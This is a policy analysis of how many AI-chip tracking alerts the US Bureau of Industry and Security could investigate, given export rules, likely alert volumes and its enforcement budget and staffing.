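# How many AI chip alerts the US Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate

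## How the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its controls cover radars, machine tools, some firearms and, since October 2022, the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling such chips to China, and Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips end up. Any such system will produce alerts, and people will have to investigate the ones that software can't dismiss.

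The under secretary who runs BIS told a House committee in July that its enforcement staff already have more cases and leads than they can handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). These staff fill at most 299 positions. How many chip alerts they could investigate in a year depends on how many of them work at each stage of an investigation and on what counts as an investigation.

### What the rules cover, and why they cover AI chips

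The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority, which the agency exercises through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations specify which items need a license for which destinations, users and uses. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), they apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another and, in certain instances, transfers inside a foreign country. A server exported lawfully to Malaysia can therefore become the subject of a violation a year later if its buyer resells it. Delivering controlled goods to a place, user or use that the rules forbid is usually called diversion.

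AI chips came under these rules because of what China's government might do with them. Prosecutors in a Florida indictment publicized by the Justice Department listed military modernization, the design and testing of weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance. The first license requirement, in October 2022, covered exports to China. In November 2023 BIS extended it to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), citing guidance BIS issued in May, reports that this requirement still stands. Another rule, in force since November 19, 2026, makes some licenses depend on how much computing power a data center rents to such companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

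Under these later rules, a chip's location alone does not always show whether it is there lawfully. A chip may be in Singapore, where the exporter's paperwork places it, and still be there unlawfully because the company that bought it has a Chinese parent. Another chip may turn up in an unexpected city because its owner moved it, with permission, between two of its own data centers. An investigator has to find out who owns the company, who uses the machines and what any license allowed.

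### The licensing arm and the enforcement arm

Two arms of BIS work on exports. Export Administration writes the rules and decides on license applications, which it reviews with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Export Enforcement detects and investigates violations. A newer office deals with foreign technology in American supply chains and does not handle chip smuggling, according to the organization chart in *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

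Enforcement still depends on the licensing arm, Export Administration, for one step. Before anyone can punish an export, engineers there must establish that it needed a license, based on the item, its performance and the rules in force on the day. This ruling is called a license determination. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, investigators and prosecutors use the engineers' work to obtain warrants and file charges, and the engineers also serve as technical witnesses in criminal matters. Hiring more agents without more engineers would only shift the backlog to license determinations.

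Inside Export Enforcement, three groups of people would deal with a chip warning. Enforcement analysts belong to the Office of Enforcement Analysis and work from records: shipping data, license files, intelligence reports. They advise on license applications, choose which foreign buyers BIS should visit and keep an internal watch list of suspect companies. (Government auditors call the analysts who choose the visits "export compliance specialists".)

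Special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement are criminal investigators with law enforcement powers. They work from field offices in larger American cities, and some have desks at other agencies.

Export control officers work from US embassies and consulates, where they visit buyers and deal with the host government. They carried out about 88 percent of the agency's visits to foreign buyers in fiscal year 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, who cover the whole world and every kind of controlled good.

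Other agencies also help enforce export rules. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative branch of the Department of Homeland Security, both have agents who pursue illegal exports of sensitive technology, and BIS has placed its own agents in some of their offices. Customs and Border Protection inspects cargo at ports and can hold or seize a shipment, but this is too late for most tracking alerts because the chips have already left the country. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Another agency may therefore investigate an alert that BIS has no time for, but it will need a license determination from BIS before the case can go far.

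### From an alert to an outcome

The warnings would come from the Chip Security Act. On December 4, 2026, the bill was not yet law, but the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The version of the act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements by the companies themselves, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking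 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). The choice matters for BIS because a ping system could report every day and an audit perhaps once a year.

A chip-tracking alert is a warning of a discrepancy, such as a chip that signals from the wrong country, stops signaling, or is missing when an auditor counts the racks. Most alerts will have ordinary explanations. An escalated alert is one that automated screening could not close, so a person must review it. It makes sense to count escalated alerts by customer site. If a data center with 5,000 tracked chips loses its network connection, the system may register 5,000 chips that have stopped signaling, but an analyst has only one site to investigate.

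The mandate is not yet in force, so how BIS would handle such an alert has to be inferred from how it handles other warnings. It would probably start with a desk review, in which an analyst compares the alert with export filings and any license, looks up the company's owners, checks the watch list and perhaps asks the chip's seller for its records. Many alerts would end at this stage.

If the documents do not settle the matter, the analyst can propose an end-use check, a visit to the buyer to confirm who has the goods and how they are used. Once a supervisor approves, the analyst notifies the foreign government or the company, and an export control officer arranges the visit through the embassy. The officer, or sometimes a special agent sent from the United States, inspects the site, collects evidence and reports back. The analyst then recommends one of three ratings, and the supervisor makes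 the final decision. "Favorable" means the goods are there and in proper use. "Unfavorable" means the check found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer or agent could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused entry or nobody could find it.

A favorable rating requires no follow-up. After an unverified or unfavorable rating, the analyst must put the company on the watch list so that its future license applications get closer scrutiny. An unverified company may also go on the public Unverified List, which adds restrictions on its trade. An unfavorable rating calls for an investigative lead, a record that the information deserves further investigation. BIS does not always follow these steps. The inspector general's auditors looked at 38 unfavorable checks connected with Russia and Belarus and found 7 for which BIS had no lead on file.

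A lead becomes a case when BIS opens an investigation and assigns it to an agent. The agent gathers business records, interviews people, obtains the license determination and, if a crime seems likely, works with federal prosecutors on warrants and charges. For civil penalties, the agent works with Commerce Department lawyers.

A case can close for lack of evidence. The other main outcomes appear below with the agency's counts. All counts except the one for the Entity List are for fiscal year 2025.

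| Outcome | What it does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Puts the recipient on notice of an apparent violation, without a fine | 455 |
| Entity List | Names a foreign company or person to whom suppliers may not send specified US goods without a license | 142 added in 2025 |
| Civil (administrative) action | Usually a fine; can also take away the right to export | 53 completed |
| Prosecution | Prison, fines, forfeiture of property | 65 convictions |

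The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who heads Export Enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this is too little to deter violations. The counts in the table cover every kind of export, including convictions for sending guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. AI chips account for a small part of the total. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, by the government's count in November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since the start of the Trump administration.

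An investigation can begin before the site visit. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, after the department's monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives this sequence from a joint statement by the two departments. The statement, issued about two years after the investigation began, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

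### Three meanings of "investigated"

In ordinary speech, saying that BIS "investigated" an alert can mean that an analyst reviewed it at a desk, an officer went to the site, or an agent opened a case. If analysts reviewed every chip alert BIS received in a year but agents opened no chip cases, an official could still correctly tell Congress that BIS had investigated every alert.

The published figures suggest how much the three differ. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, in 73 countries and for all controlled goods. In the same year, its cases produced the 53 civil actions and 65 convictions in the table, and some of those convictions came from the same investigation. Desk reviews have no comparable count. Analysts search millions of shipping records a year, but checking one record takes much less work than finding out why a data center has stopped reporting.

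Even the on-site figure can include checks that BIS has approved but not yet carried out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in the agency's case system, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit. Managers learned of this from the auditors. The relevant figure for chip alerts is therefore the number of visits made and rated.

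### Open cases and finished cases

Because cases last for years, the number open on a given day can differ severalfold from the number that agents finish in a year.

Once the number of open cases at an office stabilizes, it equals the number opened each year multiplied by the number of years each case takes. Suppose an office opens 100 cases every January and each takes four years. It has 100 open cases in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the fourth. Starting at the end of the fourth year, 100 cases finish each year and 100 new ones replace them in January, so the total stays at 400. The office then has 400 open cases but completes 100 a year.

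Real cases take about as long as those in the example. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the period the inspector general's auditors examined, and had closed 7 of them. The auditors gave up on assessing how well the agency handles its cases because seven was too few and a case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure. Most of these cases had not had time to finish, so the low number of closures is weak evidence that BIS works slowly. If BIS kept opening about 145 of these cases a year and each took four and a half years, the number of open cases would rise to around 650 before leveling off.

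The same delay would apply to chip alerts. If tracking began in 2028 and agents had the capacity to investigate the alerts that warranted a case, the number of open cases would rise that year, but most of the resulting fines and convictions would come in 2032 or later.

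## How much work the AI chip rules create

BIS has revised its AI chip rules at least once a year since October 2022, and most revisions have added a fact that investigators must establish before they can call an export unlawful. At first they needed to know what the chip was and which country it was going to. Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, they may also need to know who rents computing power from the chip's owner and how much they rent. Location tracking only helps establish the country, so investigators will have to do the other checks in addition to handling the alerts.

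### From destinations to owners

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for China. BIS could check an export using the chip's technical rating and destination, which exporters declare in their filings. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent and extended the destination controls well beyond China. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the controls covered about 40 countries before this November.

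A buyer's ownership takes longer to check than a shipment's destination. There can be several holding companies between a buyer and its ultimate parent, and the parent can change after the sale. The exporter has to check ownership before shipping, and an enforcement analyst has to check it again if an alert suggests the exporter got it wrong.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some of the checking to foundries, which make chips that other companies have designed, and to the firms that package those chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless specified evidence shows otherwise. The rule reduces the amount BIS has to inspect but gives it more claims to verify.

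In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a far more ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It set a worldwide license requirement, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power some of them could receive. To enforce it, BIS would have had to keep running totals for many countries and check security at individual data centers. BIS never had to do this work, because in May 2025, shortly before companies were due to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

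Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes the new guidance BIS issued alongside that announcement. Under the guidance, if a data center trains AI models for companies headquartered in China, a supplier should treat this as a red flag, a warning sign to resolve before shipping, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. An investigator who follows up such a sale has to find out what the supplier knew about the data center's customers.

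The withdrawal also left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies still applied, because the diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations and BIS was no longer enforcing the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). The May 2026 guidance settled the question without adding a new duty (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But some exporters may have sold chips without a license during the year of uncertainty, and anyone investigating those sales will have to address the exporter's claim to have misread the rules.

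The checking work grew again in January 2026, this time because BIS relaxed a control. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A presumption of denial takes little staff time, but approvals under the new policy come with conditions that someone has to verify: a cap on volume at half of US sales, screening of the buyer's customers, and a test of each shipment by an independent laboratory. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors it no longer sells licensed H200s, so BIS may have few such shipments to check at present. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have attached to the same defense bill as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

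### The data-center rule of November 2026

Until this November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the new rule as a significant exception to it.

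The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the sender knows the data center will supply "significant" computing power to companies covered by the 2023 ownership requirement. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating of how much computation a chip can do. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites that work as one pool count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them.

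The duties continue after delivery. If a data center has no restricted customers when its chips arrive and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator must get a license. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight warns that BIS will presume the exporter knew about the forbidden use if the data center will not supply enough information.

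Data centers that served such customers before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days of its effective date or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days end on February 17, 2027, so the licensing arm has to review each application by then. The rule's one exclusion covers computing power that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. To use it, a company files a report with BIS, and to check the report, someone has to find out what software runs on the machines.

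These duties make license determinations harder. Whoever makes one must now also establish how much capacity a data center rented out, to whom and from what date, and most of the evidence will be in a foreign company's files. A chip may be part of a violation without ever leaving its rack, in which case its location signal would look normal.

The rule may also prompt companies to report possible past violations. In its preamble, BIS maintains that an older control has always applied where a Chinese company was the real purchaser or rented more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS says companies that understood the control more narrowly should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Export Enforcement staff will have to read each one. Some of the disclosed conduct will be hard to penalize, because companies can point to earlier advice that renting out capacity was outside the rules.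 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

BIS will enforce the remote access rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it.

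### Five more countries

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the rule's summary includes only the first five countries. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parent companies, the destination, and the type and number of chips.

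This adds to the licensing arm's work, but it should make location alerts in those countries easier to resolve. Before November, a supplier could often send chips to a Malaysian company without a license, so BIS had no approved destination to compare a signal against. Now BIS will usually have either a license or a monthly report. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shares those disclosures, analysts would have a second record to check.

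### Other work for the same staff

BIS must divide its attention between AI chips and everything else it controls. Some of the Russia and Belarus cases it opened in fiscal year 2023 may still be open in 2028, when tracking alerts could be arriving. The agents who would investigate chip smugglers also pursue people who ship guns to Mexico, so an agent who spends a month preparing a firearms trial cannot spend that month investigating a data center in Johor.

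The Entity List has also grown quickly. BIS announced 140 additions on one day in December 2024 (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024), nearly as many as in all of 2025. Analysts have to search export filings for every listed party, including any using new names or addresses.

A paused regulation, usually called the Affiliates Rule, would extend the restrictions to many more companies without naming them. BIS published the rule on September 30, 2025, to cover businesses at least half owned by certain listed companies. It then suspended the rule for a year from November 10, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of early December, the rule is not in force, but it will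 return in five weeks unless BIS acts again. Analysts would then have to check who owns buyers that appear on no list, which is the same slow work that chip alerts require. The suspension ends within six weeks of the data-center deadline.

### Where location checks stand

No law yet requires chips to report their location. The Senate's version of the defense bill already contained the Chip Security Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's sources told her that the bills attached to the final package had changed little in the negotiations. If the act became law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require location reporting.

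The House committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. It appears to leave out chips already abroad that stay where they are. If so, the number of tracked chips would start near zero and grow with each year's exports, which would give BIS some time to learn how often the system raises false alarms.

Nvidia may start tracking chips sooner. On November 30 it announced a new condition for its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. They will have to run a Nvidia program called Fleet Intelligence, which can record where each processor is so that US officials can audit the records. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But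 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review.

BIS can attach conditions to licenses, so it could also require some buyers to report where their chips are. This requirement would cover more of the trade than it would have a month ago, because sales to five more countries now need a license.

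It is unclear who would receive the alerts. Nvidia's mention of audits suggests that officials would examine the records from time to time, while Nvidia or its customers would notice a missing chip first. Most false alarms would then never reach BIS, but companies with a commercial interest in the outcome would decide which alerts to pass on. If the alerts went straight to the government, BIS would avoid that conflict of interest but would have to build and run the screening software itself.

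### How many alerts to expect

No tracking mandate has produced alerts yet, so any estimate of their number rests on assumptions. If one million chips abroad report their location and the system raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of them each month, it would produce 1,000 chip alerts a month, or 12,000 a year.

BIS would investigate sites rather than chips, so its workload would be the number of sites with at least one alarm each month. That number depends on how the faults are distributed across sites. If each chip independently fails to report with probability *p* in a month, the probability that a site with *n* chips has at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 chips and a rate of 0.1 percent, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One million chips would fill 1,000 such sites, and about 630 of them would have an alarm each month. Grouping alerts by site would reduce them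 only from 12,000 a year to about 7,600.

If faults instead came from network failures that cut off whole sites, the same 1,000 chip alerts a month would come from a single site, and the year's total would be 12. The table shows both extremes for sites of different sizes, with one million chips and 12,000 chip alerts a year in every row.

| Average chips per site | Number of sites | Site alerts a year if chips fail independently | Site alerts a year if whole sites fail |
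|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4,000 | about 10,600 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7,600 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 200 | about 2,400 | 2 or 3 |

Real faults will be a mixture of isolated failures and failures that affect many chips together. Even if isolated failures caused only half of the 12,000 chip alerts, sites of 1,000 chips would still raise about 4,700 site alerts a year, nearly all of them because one or two chips had stopped reporting. BIS's workload therefore depends mostly on how its software treats a single chip that stops reporting.

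One remedy is for the software to raise an alert only when at least five chips at a site fail in the same month. If chips fail independently, this would cut the 7,600 site alerts to about 44. But a smuggler who knew the threshold could remove four chips a month from each of many sites. A more cautious system would keep every alert open for some days and close it if the chip reported again from the right place or the owner documented a repair.

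If screening of this kind closed 90 percent of the 7,600 site alerts, about 760 a year would remain as escalated alerts. If it closed 99 percent, 76 would remain.

Audits would instead produce 100 alerts a year if Commerce required an annual inventory at each of the 1,000 sites and 10 percent of the inventories did not match the records. These alerts would arrive later, and some diversion would go unnoticed. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that the House text specifies "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so an owner who expected the auditors could prepare.

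The assumed total of one million advanced chips abroad is probably too low. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, was party to deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips. Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $12 billion would pay for 300,000 chips, so one moderately well-known customer would account for 30% of the assumed total. If three million chips were tracked at sites of the same size, the 760 escalated alerts would rise to about 2,300. The number of tracked chips could still take years to reach three million if the mandate covered only new exports.

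### How many alerts would be real

Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. The prosecutors' count of defendants includes only people who were caught and charged. Megaspeed, the largest known suspected case, reportedly involves far more chips, but only some of them may have gone to China, and the government has not charged the company. If a tenth of the $12 billion worth went there, the case would add 30,000 chips to the total at the assumed price, but it is possible that none did.

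The number of alerts depends more on how many places chips are smuggled from than on how many chips are smuggled. The disappearance of 30,000 chips from one warehouse would be an enormous case but only one alert, while the disappearance of 100 chips from each of 300 sites would produce 300 alerts.

Suppose smugglers take 10,000 chips in a year, 1 percent of the one million tracked, and remove 200 from each site they use. That would involve 50 sites. If the software escalated all 50 along with the 760 false alarms, about one in 16 escalated alerts would be real.

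## Counting the budget and the staff

If one escalated alert in 16 is real, BIS also has to pay people to review the other 15. In April 2026 the agency asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. By early December Congress had not passed a full-year budget, and BIS was running on roughly its 2026 funding, with 299 positions in Export Enforcement. A position is a funded job, which may be vacant or held by someone still in training.

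### From a budget to an investigator

Congress appropriates a single sum for BIS, which the agency divides among Export Administration, Export Enforcement and a management unit that also contains the technology supply-chain office. Enforcement's share pays for agents, analysts and officers abroad, and also for managers, support staff and an office that polices American companies' participation in foreign boycotts.

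Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $191 million in fiscal year 2024. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* put enforcement's share at $86 million, or 45 percent, which paid for 247 positions. GAO found that about 9 percent of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of that year, spread evenly across its main offices. Enforcement therefore had roughly 225 people at work. About 150 of them were criminal investigators, according to the same budget document, equal to about a quarter of BIS's 585 positions.

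### Growth without a staffing plan

The agency's budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52 percent after inflation. Its positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 added positions went to the supply-chain office. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, gaining about seven a year.

Export Administration went from 217 positions to 218, while the number of license determinations it made rose by about half, from 2,222 in 2013 to 3,411 in 2023.

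Some of the growth came from emergency money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress gave BIS an extra $22 million, and the agency used part of it to create 57 temporary positions. It later moved 56 of the people in them into permanent positions that were funded but vacant, 26 of them in enforcement.

GAO's main criticism was that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Such a plan starts with a workload assessment, which measures what tasks the staff do, how often they do them, and how long each one takes. BIS did a workload assessment in 2016 to guide its budgets for 2018 through 2022. GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017, and officials could not say what had happened to it because the employees who worked on it had left.

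BIS gave GAO a March 2024 document that described a growing workload and a need for more enforcement and technical staff. BIS said the numbers came from a staffing model, but it did not include the model in the material it provided. Officials also told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget request. The experience of the two budget cycles since then partly supports this explanation, because Congress funded much less than BIS asked for in the first and is late with the second. Still, an agency can measure how long a site visit takes without knowing next year's budget.

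GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed but has made no visible progress since. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to any of the review's four recommendations, and GAO still lists all four as open.

There are no published figures for hours per task, so outsiders have to estimate capacity from what the staff complete in a year. They also cannot tell from public information whether the 669 enforcement positions BIS now wants are too many or too few.

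### The 2026 request and what Congress gave

BIS first sought a large expansion in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. It had operated in 2025 under a full-year extension of its $191 million budget, and it asked for $303 million and 830 positions. Of the 245 additional positions, 226 were for enforcement, including 193 special agents. The other 19 were for engineers and scientists who would make license determinations.

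By July 2025 both the House and Senate spending bills contained an increase for BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and Kessler had told Congress the month before that most of the money would go to hiring hundreds of people. Congress enacted $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That gave BIS 39 percent of the increase it had requested.

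By Kessler's figures, enforcement received $122 million and 299 positions. That is 52 more positions than in 2024, while BIS had asked for an increase of 226. Enforcement got about a third of the extra money requested but less than a quarter of the extra positions.

One reason may be that each position now costs more. Enforcement's budget came to about $348,000 per position in 2024 and $408,000 in 2026. These sums are much larger than a salary because the budget also covers travel, law enforcement vehicles and medical care for families posted abroad. A 10 percent larger budget therefore won't necessarily pay for 10 percent more people, especially if many of the new jobs are overseas.

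### The 2027 request

The request for fiscal year 2027 is larger again. It would more than double Kessler's enforcement unit, from 299 positions to 669 and from $122 million to $301 million, though he told the House committee in July that the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger".

The rest of the budget fits Kessler's figure of $301 million for enforcement better than Torres's figure, which is about $255 million of the $450 million total. In 2026 the other parts of BIS had $113 million. Kessler listed two increases for them: $11.7 million, mostly for engineers, and $20 million for investigations that support tariffs. He asked for no increase for the supply-chain office. The two increases would bring the other parts to about $145 million and leave about $305 million for enforcement. If enforcement received only $255 million, about $50 million of the request would have no stated purpose.

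The $255 million figure may leave out spending that the government does not classify as defense-related. It is 85 percent of $301 million, and in the 2026 budget request BIS classified a similar share of enforcement spending as defense-related ($158 million of $192 million, or 82 percent). This explanation is a guess based on the similar proportions. Either way, $301 million is the figure to compare with 2026's $122 million, because Kessler gave both on the same basis.

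Summaries of the request also make it easy to count 40 people twice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) lists 290 more enforcement agents "domestically", 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 40 more export control officers abroad. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) adds 23 support specialists. Counted separately, the four groups add up to 410 new enforcement positions, but Kessler's totals allow for only 370, which is the sum without the 40 officers abroad.

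The 40 officers are therefore almost certainly among the 290 agents. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* supports this reading, because it describes a single $151.9 million item that covers both the new agents and the larger overseas staff. About 250 of the 290 would then work in the United States, and they would open and run most of the new cases.

The request also includes 38 engineers for license determinations. When BIS wrote its 2026 request, it had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 agents, or one for every four or five agents. BIS now has just under 200 agents. Adding 250 agents and 38 engineers would leave one engineer for about every six agents. Each engineer would serve more agents than before, but BIS would avoid the worst backlog in license determinations.

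### What Congress has done so far

A subcommittee version of the House bill, printed on April 24, would give BIS the full $450 million it requested (House Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026)). The Senate committee's draft, released on November 12, would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026)).

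Neither text sets an amount for enforcement or a number of positions. Enforcement would have about $265 million if BIS took the Senate's entire $36 million cut from that unit, or about $277 million if it cut every unit by the same proportion. The new enforcement positions in the request cost about $484,000 each on average, so the Senate draft would pay for roughly 300 to 320 of them instead of 370.

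The two texts differ more in how long the money lasts. The House version would let BIS keep $180 million until it is spent, while the Senate draft would allow this for $94 million. BIS would have to commit the rest by September 30, 2027. This matters if the budget arrives late, because an agency cannot use expired money to pay next year's salaries. The House version would therefore make it easier to pay recruits who start after September.

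For now BIS has neither sum. President Trump signed a temporary funding law on September 2 that keeps agencies running through December 11. The law funds them largely at fiscal year 2026 levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). By late November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none. Akin says the Senate drafts will almost certainly never reach a committee vote but could serve as a basis for negotiation.

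The table sets these figures beside those of earlier years. The bills set no figures for the cells marked with a dash.

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | BIS positions | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | 585 | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | about 630 (inferred) | $122 million | 299 |
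| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 | $301 million | 669 |
| 2027, House subcommittee bill | $450 million | – | – | – |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | $414.2 million | – | – | – |
| 2027, temporary funding | about $235 million a year | about 630 (inferred) | about $122 million a year | 299 |

The inferred total subtracts the new positions BIS has asked for, in enforcement and elsewhere, from the 1,077 it wants.

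As of December 3, Congress had not agreed on how to fund the government after December 11, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Another temporary funding law is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said in November that he had heard people discuss only an extension until February or March (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, prefers February (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*), and the White House has asked for March 31. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so they would write the final bill.

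A temporary funding law normally keeps an agency at its existing funding level and provides no money for new programs (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The only exceptions are those Congress grants, called anomalies. The White House sent Congress a 12-page list of anomalies it wants. Rosenberg's article and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describe the main items, including submarines, missile defense, wildfires and the Moon program. BIS is not among these, but a bureau this small could be on the full list without either article mentioning it.

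If the temporary funding runs to March 31, half the fiscal year will have passed before BIS can pay for any of the 370 new enforcement positions, though it can still recruit for vacancies among the existing 299. Its funding from April is also uncertain. The 2026 bills looked promising in July 2025 too, but Congress funded 23 percent of the enforcement positions BIS requested. The same share of the 370 would add about 85 positions.

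### Vacancies, departures and borrowed agents

If the 2024 vacancy rate still holds, about 272 of the 299 enforcement positions are filled. Fewer than 200 of those employees are special agents, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. That number is plausible because BIS had about 150 agents when it wrote its 2026 request and has since gained at most 52 enforcement positions, some of them for other kinds of staff.

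According to the same account, about a dozen agents are overseas, while Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials there. He may have counted positions or included staff who are not agents.

Commerce assigned some BIS agents to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick after members of his regular security detail quit. Two former officials told The Atlantic that three or four agents typically served at a time. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing a historically high level of credible threats against him, and said it had increased the number of BIS agents, without giving figures. Four agents are only about 2 percent of the force, but enforcement as a whole gained about seven positions a year between 2013 and 2024.

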